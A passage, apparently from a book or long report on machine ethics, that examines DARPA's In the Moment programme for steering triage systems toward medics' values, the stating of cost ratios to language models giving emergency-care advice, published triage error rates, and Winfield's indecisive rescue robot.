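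Hu and colleagues strengthened the effect of the instructions with a form of voting. The model answers five times under the instructions for the target and five times under the opposite instructions. The system subtracts the second set of votes from the first and picks the answer with the highest result. With invented votes for the thief's case and a target of high moral desert, this could give:

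| | Treat the thief first | Treat the other person first |
|---|---|---|
| Votes under high moral desert | 3 | 2 |
| Votes under low moral desert | 5 | 0 |
| Difference | −2 | 2 |

The system treats the other person first, although the model mostly chose the thief under both sets of instructions. The model votes for the thief in both rounds because the thief's injuries are worse, so subtracting one round from the other removes much of the injuries' influence. This helps the system score well in tests, where the labels depend only on the attribute. In a real emergency, it could lead the system to disregard how badly someone is hurt, even when that is the best reason for treating them first.

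### What the alignment scores mean

The usual test is alignment accuracy, the percentage of cases in which a system picks the answer labelled for its target. A model without a target gives the same answer whether the researchers want a high or a low one, so it is right about half the time. The first three results below come from Hu and colleagues and the other two, which average the high and low targets, from Ravichandran and colleagues:

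| System tested on the triage dataset | Alignment accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B), no target | 49% high, 51% low |
| Llama 2 (13B), with instructions | 80% high, 76% low |
| Llama 2 (13B), with instructions and voting | 83% high, 86% low |
| Four newer language models, with instructions | 66% to 75% |
| Two versions of Kaleido, a model trained to judge how values bear on a situation | 81% and 83% |

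Instructions clearly change what most of these models do, but Falcon-7B scored no better with them (58 per cent on high targets and 39 per cent on low ones) than without them. With voting, it scored below 50 per cent on both. For Llama 2, five votes under the target's own instructions were no better than one, and voting helped only when it included answers given under the opposite instructions.

The percentages are imprecise because they come from few scenarios. Mistral-7B scored 83 per cent on moral desert, which means 20 correct answers out of 24 (12 scenarios, each with a high and a low target). It must therefore have switched its answer as instructed in at least eight of the 12 scenarios. Kaleido's perfect score on protocol focus comes from only three scenarios. These models are also old, and current ones would probably follow such instructions more reliably.

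Better scores would not show that the systems are good at triage. Ravichandran and colleagues concede that they did not connect alignment with clinical usefulness. They also concede that they steered each model by only one attribute at a time, whereas a real medic has many attributes at once.

### Scoring the options before choosing

Steering a model by its instructions also makes its reasons hard to check. Hu and colleagues' system can display an explanation picked at random from those that came with the winning answer. In the field-hospital scenario, Llama 2's explanation was that splitting the patients would let the medic concentrate on the most critical ones, but the scenario does not say that her three patients are the most critical.

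Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, separate the judging from the choosing. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, works as follows:

1. The language model receives the definition of one attribute and five similar cases that already have scores.
2. It scores all the options on that attribute from 0 to 1, side by side, and gives a reason for each score.
3. It repeats this for every attribute in the target.
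4. A fixed rule selects the option whose scores are closest to the target, measured as a straight-line distance.

For example, suppose a medic's target is 0.8 for merit focus and 0.3 for affiliation focus. A soldier from her unit has crashed a truck while drunk, and a stranger has been hurt pulling people out of it. With invented scores, treating the soldier first gets 0.1 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation, and treating the stranger first gets 0.9 and 0.1. The distances from the target are:

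- soldier first: √(0.7² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.92
- stranger first: √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22

The system therefore treats the stranger first. This version fits Moor's idea of an explicit ethical agent better than the one steered by instructions, because it scores each consideration and uses the scores to choose. People can inspect the scores, and the system can reuse them for another medic without running the language model again.

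However, the calculation does not include the casualties' injuries. Unless the language model takes them into account when it scores the options, the system will make the same choice whether the soldier has a broken wrist or is bleeding to death. A designer could fix this by adding medical urgency as an attribute, but the target would then need to include how much weight each medic wants to give it.

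The rule can also turn a mild preference into an absolute one. If merit is the only attribute and the options score 0.1 and 0.9, every target above 0.5 leads to the same choice, so a medic at 0.55 gets the same triage as a medic at 1. Cohn and colleagues suggest that a system could sample from a medic's profile, which would reproduce how often she favours blameless casualties. But chance would then decide which casualties the system favours, as it decided when the pill-sorting robot would deceive its learner.

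Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that its software for the programme's triage phase used this kind of scoring, but the published tests by Adams and colleagues used moral questions from Reddit and ratings of chatbot answers. Most average accuracies were between 55 and 59 per cent and the best was 68, while guessing between two answers would give about 50. Language models tend to choose answers that score high on moral attributes, which makes it hard to steer them towards low targets. The method's fixed rule reduced this problem, which gave it a clear advantage over instructions.

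### Would medics delegate to it?

The programme's central claim is that people will delegate more readily to a system that shares their tendencies. In a pilot study, Smith and colleagues asked 263 civilians without medical training to judge triage decisions that either matched or contradicted their own. Matching decisions raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87 per cent (p = 0.02). Explanations made the most difference when people already agreed with the system, so explanations seem to reinforce trust more than create it.

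McVay and colleagues then recruited 75 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and analysed data from 64. Participants first answered probes that measured the four attributes. The researchers then showed them decisions made by systems with targets close to their own profiles, systems with targets far from those profiles, and a baseline system with no target. Participants rated their trust in each system.

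The more closely a system's decisions matched a participant's own tendencies, the more she trusted it, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. Squared, these figures mean that alignment accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The rest must come from other factors, such as how trusting the participant is in general or how competent the decisions looked.

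The result for delegation was clearer. When participants had to choose between an aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. Each one-unit increase in alignment multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.75. It makes sense that this effect looks stronger, because a small difference in trust can settle a choice between two systems.

But a forced choice does not show that a medic would delegate to either system if she could make the decision herself. Kitware's own accounts are inconsistent about this distinction. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a target of raising the preference for aligned systems over baseline ones from 60 to 85 per cent. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same target as the proportion of decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be a far more impressive result.

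These figures come from conference slides, which do not explain why the analysis left out 11 of the recruits. Formal publications on the question include the four-page *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) and *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October 2025.

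McVay and colleagues also report that the profiles predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. This suggests that the probes measure something real about people, but it doesn't test the software.

A British trial used the same tools in October 2025. Participants reviewed the responses of a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI system, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 news story from Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory. Hiding this keeps opinions about machines out of the results, but it also means that the trial measured trust in a like-minded human colleague, whereas medics in the field would know they were using software. The story doesn't report the trial's results.

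Dstl imagines one experienced medic's principles guiding other practitioners. The American results suggest a problem with that plan, since medics who do not share the expert's priorities would probably trust the system less. They might be wrong to do so if the expert is better at triage.

DARPA wants people to be willing to trust the technology "and not be foolish to do so". The delegation studies test only whether people are willing to trust it. A medic who favours her own unit may well trust software that also favours it, but her trust is not evidence that the software treats casualties properly.

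### The rule of medical neutrality

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. It also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinions or similar criteria. A medic must therefore treat a badly wounded enemy before a lightly wounded comrade. Merit focus and affiliation focus measure how far she departs from this rule, and a system with a high target for either would also depart from it when making decisions for her.

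The thief's case is a street crime, so the convention does not govern it. But suppose an enemy soldier is badly hurt by his own bomb, and a soldier who tried to stop him has a minor wound. A system that applied the same reasoning as in the thief's case would treat the soldier with the minor wound first, which the convention forbids.

Even when these attributes only break ties, they can give some casualties priority for a reason that is not medical. Dstl's example of affiliation focus specifies that the injuries are comparable, so the medic needs another way to choose whom to treat first. She could start with the nearer casualty, whichever side he is on, whereas a system that always starts with her comrades favours them for their affiliation. The published example cannot be defended as tie-breaking, because the thief's injuries are worse.

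A more persuasive argument is that researchers can measure a tendency without endorsing it. Medics presumably have these biases whether or not anyone measures them, and a medic could learn from her profile that she favours her own unit more than she realised. The software could also help correct such a bias, since the researchers can set a low target for merit and affiliation as easily as a high one. But a system with a low target no longer copies a medic who cares about blame.

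Designers could fix both attributes at neutral values for everyone and copy only the others, such as search or stay. The adjustable care robot similarly separated fixed rules from personal settings. Designers would still need to test the result, because removing affiliation from the target does not remove any bias the language model has learned. Medics might also like such a system less. McVay and colleagues report overall trust figures, so their results do not show how much of that trust depended on the system sharing preferences that the convention rules out.

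Even a lawful profile reflects the values of the medic rather than those of the people she treats. A care-home resident could at least choose her robot's settings, but nobody can ask unconscious casualties whether they would prefer a medic who stays with a patient or one who searches for others.

### DARPA's own treatment of ethics and law

DARPA planned for these questions from the start by making one of the programme's four technical areas responsible for legal, moral and ethical expertise and for developing a process for ethical operations. *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (DARPA, 2023) names a University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses as the teams in charge of this work. Advisers from both discussed the programme with its researchers in a DARPA podcast (2024).

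The technical papers show less of this work. The ethics statement by Hu and colleagues covers biases inherited from training data, malicious use, and a system for recording design decisions. It does not mention the laws of war or discuss whether a military triage system should have a setting for low fairness. Such a setting is defensible in an experiment, since the researchers wanted to know how far they could steer a model, but developers would need a reason to keep it in a system for use in the field.

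Descriptions of the programme also differ on how much control people would have. In 2023 Turek expected the research to support both full and partial automation, with humans able to override the algorithm. A programme description quoted by Smith and colleagues refers instead to algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", and Kitware uses the same phrase for phase 2. A medic who reviews each ranking can reject one that puts her comrades ahead of a dying enemy, but without that review the software itself has to contain a rule against such rankings.

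### From casualties to computer networks

DARPA originally planned to move from small-unit triage in phase 1 to mass casualties in phase 2. According to Kitware, phase 2 began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, where a system has to balance keeping data confidential, keeping it accurate and keeping services available. Medical research continued, as the British trial with simulated mass casualties shows, but Kitware's account of its current work is mostly about defending networks.

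The method transfers easily because researchers can replace one list of attributes with another. In Phase 2, the software also predicts which attributes are relevant when several conflict. This addresses a weakness of the earlier triage work, and a triage system could use the same improvement.

Success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that medics should use these systems. An organisation is entitled to prefer shutting down a server to risking a leak, so a system that copies its security chief carries out the organisation's own priorities. A medic has no comparable right to decide that blameless casualties matter more. Researchers would have to return to medicine to find out whether aligned systems save more lives, or whether medics notice when a system matched to their values makes a clinical mistake.

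McVay and colleagues suggest several future medical uses. The software could serve as an emergency back-up for medics, which would raise all the problems of battlefield triage. It could also support patient advocates by bringing a patient's lifestyle and treatment priorities into medical decisions. That seems a better use of the method, because the software would copy the values of the person receiving the treatment.

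## Emergency triage by language model: stating the cost of a missed emergency

A language model that advises people whether to go to hospital can wrongly tell a caller having a heart attack to stay at home, or send one with indigestion to an emergency department. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, split the advice into two judgements: the probability that the caller needs emergency care, and a cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. DARPA's programme copies several tendencies of one medic, whereas the cost ratio is a single number that anyone can write down and dispute.

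### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the caller needs emergency care. An unnecessary referral has a cost of 1, and a missed emergency has a cost of *R*. Referring the caller is a mistake if she has no emergency, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. Keeping her at home is a mistake if she has one, so its expected cost is *pR*. Referral is therefore better when *pR* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* > 1/(1 + *R*).

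Suppose her chest pain has a one in fifty chance of being a real emergency (*p* = 0.02):

| Cost ratio *R* | Refer if *p* exceeds | Expected cost of referring | Expected cost of not referring | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.98 | 0.02 | Stay at home |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.98 | 0.20 | Stay at home |
| 50 | 1.96% | 0.98 | 1.00 | Go to hospital |

The medical facts are the same in all three rows. A ratio of 50 means accepting up to 50 wasted trips to catch one emergency, so with a one-in-fifty chance of an emergency, she only just qualifies.

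Like the Andersons' utilitarian program Jeremy, this method multiplies the size of each harm by its likelihood. But a single ratio treats a missed stroke and a missed appendicitis as equally bad. It also covers only the choice between the emergency department and all other advice, so a service that sometimes tells people to see a doctor this week needs a second ratio for that decision.

### The ratios that nobody chose

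Yamin and colleagues took their cases from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, who had written them to test OpenAI's consumer health service. One describes a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once that morning, without pain, and now feels fine. Each case has 16 versions, which vary the patient's race and sex, whether someone has offered a misleading opinion about the symptoms, and whether there is an obstacle to getting care, such as poor insurance. With supplementary cases, this made 1,248 variants. For each one, Yamin and colleagues did the following:

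1. They asked the model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs.
2. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no.
3. They repeated the second question with each of seven stated cost ratios, from 1:100 (a wasted trip is 100 times worse) to 100:1 (a missed emergency is 100 times worse).

They then looked for the probability threshold that best reproduced each model's decisions and converted it into a cost ratio. For example, a model that refers patients above a 20 per cent probability of an emergency behaves as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as a wasted trip, because 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. They tested GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash, each at three levels of reasoning.

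Without instructions, the models behaved as if they had a cost ratio. These ratios reflected a moderate to strong preference for safety and varied with both the model and its reasoning level. A hospital that lowers a model's reasoning level to save money could therefore change its triage policy without knowing it.

Asking the model which ratio it uses is an unreliable way to find out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* with four older model configurations on diagnoses such as diabetes and heart disease. All four did poorly at describing the costs that best explained their own decisions.

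In the later study, Yamin and colleagues also conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals. The service caught only 48 per cent of emergencies and wrongly sent about 10 per cent of other patients to hospital, while the more capable models in the main comparison caught 94 to 100 per cent, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28 per cent. Yet all the models, including the GPT-5-mini that reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, were good at ranking patients by risk. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, each model had a 95 to 99 per cent chance of assigning the emergency the higher probability.

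That is plausible but hard to establish from these cases. The 64 emergencies in the main comparison are 16 versions each of only four vignettes, and they cover just two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The researchers also concede that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate, so no single cost ratio fully explains its decisions. On a larger set that included less certain emergencies, the models ranked patients somewhat less well (0.88 to 0.94).

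Their account also seems to contradict itself. Every model leaned towards safety when measured against its own probabilities, but ChatGPT Health leaned heavily towards under-triage when measured against the doctors' labels. Both can be true if the underlying model underestimates risk. Suppose it refers anyone it gives more than a 20 per cent chance of needing emergency care, which is a cautious threshold. If it gives a patient with ketoacidosis only a 15 per cent chance, it still won't refer her.

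### Telling the model which ratio to use

Stating how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary visit usually changed the decisions in the intended direction. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini with reasoning that it was five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies the model caught rose by roughly 50 per cent, without more unnecessary referrals. On the larger set, the gain was roughly 30 per cent, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

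How closely the models followed the stated ratio varied:

- GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed it closely over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly responded, even to large changes in the ratio.
- The Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. A hospital that asked for 100:1 would get a less cautious system than it had specified.

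The ratio may not account for all of the improvement over the baseline. Yamin and colleagues describe their instructions as ordinary language, but the prompt they print lists the two costs as numbers, describes the model as trained in decision analysis, and instructs it to minimise the expected cost. The baseline prompt includes none of this. An instruction to consider probabilities might improve a model's decisions whatever the ratio, but it cannot explain why decisions changed from one stated ratio to another, since those prompts differed only in the numbers.

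### Applying the threshold outside the model

A hospital can also ask the model only for a probability and have a simple program compare it with a threshold, which the program will apply every time. In Moor's terms, the combined system is a modest explicit ethical agent, because it stores a value judgement in the threshold and uses it to choose.

The threshold shouldn't always come straight from the formula, because most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often patients really needed emergency care. Suppose a hospital chooses a ratio of 10, which means referring patients whose real risk exceeds about 9 per cent. Its past cases show that when the model gave a probability of 30 per cent, about 9 per cent of patients had an emergency. The program should then refer patients when the model's probability is above 30 per cent. Someone inspecting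 the software might put 30 per cent into the formula, get a ratio of only about 2.3, and wrongly conclude that the hospital cared less about missed emergencies than it does.

Yamin and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from a modest sample of locally reviewed cases. The sample can't be too small, because if 2 per cent of callers have an emergency, 500 cases will contain only about ten emergencies. The hospital would also have to repeat this when it changed the model or when its patients changed. Adjusting the threshold can't help if the model ranks the wrong patients as high-risk.

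Stating the threshold in the prompt worked about as well as stating the costs. But it doesn't solve the calibration problem, and the model can still fail to apply the threshold.

### How often language models get triage wrong

Published error rates vary widely, partly because the tests measure different things. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked ChatGPT Health to assign vignettes to one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same vignettes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented psychiatric cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues,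 2026) compared seven models' answers with doctors' decisions, using the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* covers a broader range of software.

| System | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | 52% of emergencies | 65% of non-urgent cases |
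| Six models on the same four emergency vignettes (Fraile Navarro and colleagues) | 17%, 21% or 50% of answers, depending on the format | Not possible for emergencies |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases (Weilnhammer and colleagues) | 5.5% of emergencies | 54% of routine cases |
| GPT-5 Instant, hospital records (Nedos and colleagues) | Missed over 75% of admissions | Would admit about 15% of patients whom doctors did not |
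| Qwen 3, hospital records (Nedos and colleagues) | Missed about 21% of admissions | Would admit about 43% of patients whom doctors did not |
| AI triage tools in primary care (systematic review) | 2% to 17% | 8% to 29% |

The 52 per cent figure for ChatGPT Health is alarming, but 28 of its 33 errors on emergencies concerned the asthma attack. One answer described rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing but then discounted it, noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. ChatGPT Health made no such errors on textbook emergencies like stroke and anaphylaxis. It also sent none of the non-urgent patients to the emergency department, though it told most of them to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home.

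The answer format also affects how often models under-triage. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original format, which requires a letter from A to D, the six models under-triaged emergencies in 17 per cent of answers. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the models replied in their own words to a message written as a patient might write it, but was 21 per cent when they had to answer the same message with a single letter. All the free-text errors were recommendations to be seen the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24–48 hours". Many also told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood test at home was high. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. Format might also explain part of the gap between ChatGPT Health, which chose among four levels, and the models that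 Yamin and colleagues asked for a yes or no.

The psychiatric chatbots mostly erred in the other direction, with 763 of their 786 wrong answers being too urgent. They ranked the cases similarly but set different thresholds between levels, and those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted each chatbot's levels, which improved its accuracy without missing more emergencies, but they tested this only on reworded versions of the same cases. The chatbots stated high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they missed, so their confidence did not help identify these errors.

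A better threshold would not fix GPT-5 Instant's performance on the Greek records, because its recommendations barely distinguished the patients doctors admitted from those they did not. It recommended admission for under 25 per cent of the first group and about 15 per cent of the second. Qwen separated the groups better but recommended admission for far too many patients. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a hospital would have to check on its own patients whether a model's errors came from how it ranked patients or from its threshold for admission.

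Correcting the average threshold can also leave some groups worse off. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five models on emergency-department cases, changing only the patient's sex. The change altered DeepSeek-V3.1's triage level in 12 per cent of cases, and these alterations disadvantaged women about twice as often as men. The models also underused the most urgent level. Gemini 3 Flash assigned it to 1.6 per cent of patients, although 16.8 per cent belonged there.

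These tests mostly give the model a complete description of the patient, which a frightened person at home may not provide. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain decided what to do in invented medical situations, with or without a chatbot. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56 per cent of cases. People using them did so in under 44 per cent, no better than those who used a search engine or their own knowledge, and they tended to underestimate the urgency. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, but a cost ratio in any system affects only its advice and can't supply a symptom that the patient forgot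 to mention.

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with older software, the rule-based symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's urgent-care service. The chatbots caught all five emergencies and the symptom checker missed one, but five cases are too few to show which is safer.

### Who should set the ratio?

Yamin and colleagues say that no single ratio is correct for everyone. They suggest that a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public-health payer could reasonably want different ratios.

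The patient has a strong claim to choose, because she may die if the advice is wrong. But an unnecessary visit also takes a doctor's time away from other patients, and she has little reason to take that into account. If she is worried about the bill, she might also choose a lower ratio than she would if care were free. If individual clinicians chose instead, the same symptoms could lead to different advice depending on who was on duty.

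A hospital knows how crowded it is and can compare the effects of different settings. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 callers have an emergency. One system catches 94 per cent of emergencies and wrongly refers 12 per cent of the other callers, while a second catches all of them and wrongly refers 28 per cent. These figures are the ends of the ranges that Yamin and colleagues measured. The second system catches three more emergencies but makes 152 more unnecessary referrals, or about 51 for each extra emergency caught. The hospital should prefer it only if its cost ratio is higher than 51. But a hospital also has money at stake. An overcrowded one may want fewer visits, and one that earns a fee for each visit may want more.

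A regulator can't know the conditions at every hospital, but it could set a minimum ratio and require makers to show that their systems follow it. A minimum matters most for consumer chatbots, because patients use them without a hospital's involvement. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do, whether or not the law classifies it as a medical device. Yamin and colleagues want tests at several cost ratios, since testing only the default setting can make a controllable system look unsafe or an uncontrollable one look acceptable. If no ratio is specified, they would have the system ask for one or use a published default that favours safety.

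The best arrangement is probably a legal minimum ratio, which hospitals could exceed as long as they publish the ratio they choose. The patient would still make the final decision, since she can ignore the advice. A system could help her by giving its estimate of the risk along with its recommendation, so that a patient told she has a one in fifty chance of an emergency could decide whether that is worth the trip. But with most current models, she would first need to know whether about one in fifty patients given that estimate actually have an emergency.

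## How these systems fail when values conflict

None of the eight approaches has yet settled conflicts between values for large numbers of real people. They differ in where their principles come from, how much they may do without a person's approval, and how their builders tested them:

| System | Source of the principle | Form | Authority | How tested | Used on real patients or residents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
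| MedEthEx | Ethicists' answers to four cases | Learned rule with four clauses | Advises a clinician | Fourteen further cases | No reported use |
| METHAD | Published cases, some with answers from the team's ethicists | Network of weighted factors | Advises clinicians | Cross-validation on 69 cases | No |
| The Andersons' care robot | The project ethicist's answers to cases | Learned rule that ranks actions by duties | Acts, and can notify an overseer | Written dilemmas, simulation, physical prototype | No reported use |
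| The Dublin care robot | Chosen settings, fixed rules and a practitioner's judgements | Two weights, a risk limit and a case library | Acts | Simulated home, review by ethicists | No |
| SLEEC robots | Ethicists, lawyers, clinicians and engineers | Written rules with exceptions | Most act; DAISY assists staff | Consistency checks, models, prototypes | Feasibility study of DAISY at one hospital |
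| Ventilator scores | Doctors and ethicists, with later changes after complaints | Points and tie-breakers | Bind a triage officer | Records of past admissions | Official policy, but little known use |
| In the Moment | One person's measured tendencies | Target score for each attribute | Proposals range from advice to acting without review | Written scenarios, simulations, trust studies | No |
| Triage with a cost ratio | Whoever states the ratio | One number | Advises the patient | Written cases | No, though chatbots already give such advice without a stated ratio |

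Winfield (2025) wrote in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that the real world still had no ethical robots and probably would not have any for some years. DAISY, which arrived at its hospital in March 2025, comes closest to an exception, but its written rules put it near the border between implicit and explicit ethical agents.

### One mistake, four possible causes

The same behavior in a care robot can have several causes, and each needs a different repair. Suppose a robot calls the nurse because a resident has refused a vitamin. The robot may have mistaken the vitamin for a heart drug, or it may have no way to record which medicine she refused. The weights it gives to competing values may suit most medicines but not one that hardly matters. Or it may be doing what the manager wanted by reporting every refusal, although nobody asked the residents.

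A system with a sound ethical principle can still act wrongly if its inputs are wrong. When a man refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, MedEthEx reverses its advice if his doctor wrongly doubts that his faith is his own. The Andersons' robot treats a misheard "No, what?" as a refusal, and the SLEEC fall rule counts a concussed woman's mumbled "no" as her choice. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reviewed several ethical machines, including the Andersons', and found that their case studies mostly avoided this problem because the builders either interpreted the situation by very simple means or supplied the facts in a form the machine could use.

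Better sensors would help only with some facts. Dennis and Fisher point out that a robot can simulate a collision, but that a simulation is a poor way to find out whether an action threatens someone's autonomy. Sometimes the robot has to ask the person. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home robot might check that a smoker knows the risks and then leave him to smoke.

Accurate sensors can't make up for a consideration the designers left out. METHAD omits justice, the later version of the Andersons' robot has no input for the danger of missing a particular medicine, and one of DARPA's selection rules compares casualties' merit and affiliation but not their injuries. Testers can reveal such an omission by staging one refusal with a painkiller and another with a heart drug, but only if they have thought of the missing fact.

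Misleading weights are harder to find, because the system uses the right facts and usually responds well. METHAD recommended overriding some competent patients' refusals of treatment because its training cases rarely set autonomy against a large medical benefit. If one case in 50 involves such a conflict, a system that gets all of these wrong and everything else right is still right 98 per cent of the time. A score can also mislead for a whole group, as when SOFA overstated Black patients' risk of death.

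Some systems work as specified but apply values that nobody had the right to impose. Triage software could copy a medic's preference for her own unit, and a short-staffed care home could give autonomy more weight to reduce its nurses' work. Nobody seems to have chosen the language models' cost ratios. Improving the accuracy of such a system only makes it apply the wrong value more reliably. Researchers have shown that people can alter an explicit ethical rule to produce harmful behaviour.

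### The robot that could not choose whom to save

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to give physical robots moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. The Andersons' robot reminded people to take their medicine, while Winfield's had the much simpler task of stopping others from falling into a hole.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used small wheeled robots in an arena about two metres across. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. One robot, called A, received its position. Another, H, stood in for a human and drove straight towards the hole without being able to detect it. Every half second, a simulator linked to A predicted what would happen over the next ten seconds if A took each of about 30 possible actions. The team illustrates the decision with four actions and a danger score from 0 (safe) to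 10 (fatal):

| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever A does, A takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the human. Here, A moves ahead and to the right, risking a low-speed collision. In the experiment, A drove into H's path, and H's own obstacle avoidance turned H away from the hole. A rescued H in every run.

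The team then added a second stand-in, H2, the same distance from the hole, so that A would detect both dangers at about the same time. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post that, in 33 runs, A saved only one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It therefore saved at least one in 58 per cent of runs, although he says there was clearly time to save one in the others.

The videos showed that A would set off towards one robot, turn towards the other, and reach neither in time, which Winfield calls dithering. He told the Australian magazine Create Digital that the robot recalculated the consequences "from scratch" every half second, so it could change its decision just as often. It had no short-term memory and did not take into account that it was already on its way to H. When it did save one, chance had usually helped. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at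 exactly the same moment, so sometimes one was in danger slightly earlier and A reached it before the other became a distraction.

Winfield and colleagues explain that the lack of memory had a purpose, because starting afresh corrected errors in the simulation, which wrongly assumed that H would travel in a perfectly straight line. When only one person was in danger, frequent recalculation made the rescue more reliable.

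The team gave A no rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to rank the two, but A could have picked one at random and stuck to its choice. Both would then have had the same chance of rescue, and A would probably have saved at least one of them in most of the 14 failed runs.

Winfield's group later repeated the experiment with Nao robots, the humanoid model that the Andersons used. Winfield (2018) reports in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* that the rescuer switched targets in three of five trials, and he calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". The designers had refused to write a priority rule, but a footnote adds that the robot would also favour the slower of two people, as a side effect of how it selects actions.

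### What changed in later versions

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the decision procedure to explicitly rank outcomes for humans above outcomes for the robot. They then used model checking, which examines every possible run of a program, to prove that the procedure followed this ranking. For example, it chose an action that would let a human fall only if every other action would too.

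Dennis and colleagues also tested the new procedure in a simulated robot on a grid of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and two humans who might move towards it. One human never fell in, but the other did 71.9 per cent of the time. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, leaving the hole between it and the second human. They call the result an artefact of their crude simulation, and it would have changed if the robot had chosen at random between equally good squares. But they acknowledge a more general weakness. The procedure judges one action at a time, so it can't detect when a harmless move now will leave only bad options later.

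The proof was still correct, because whenever the robot detected a human in danger and had a safe path to that human, it prevented the fall. As with the SLEEC checkers, proving that a machine follows its priorities doesn't show that the results will be acceptable. The priority order also ranked humans above robots without ranking one human above another, and the team assumed that someone else would set the priorities.

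In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues describe a later design that added a planner that could propose actions to prevent harm, a recorder that logged the reasoning behind each decision, and logical rules that the team could verify. They used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the rules, but only as an illustration. They note that these laws offer no way to choose when two people are in danger and only one can be saved.

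### When triage systems keep changing the order

A triage system that ranks patients again whenever new readings arrive could fail in the same way as Winfield's robot. Suppose two casualties each need five uninterrupted minutes of treatment, and their scores are so close that small measurement errors are equally likely to put either one first. If the system ranks them every minute and the medic always treats whoever is ranked first, the chance that the first five rankings all put the same casualty first is only 1 in 16. The medic would probably spend those minutes walking between them, and both could die even if each ranking was reasonable.

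*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of such systems, describes a similar problem in the Nao version of the rescue robot. If the world changed while the robot was pursuing a new goal, its software could create another goal that took priority, and the process could repeat. The Andersons' robot also ranks its actions repeatedly, but its inputs include "reminded" and "warned", which give it a simple memory of what it has already done.

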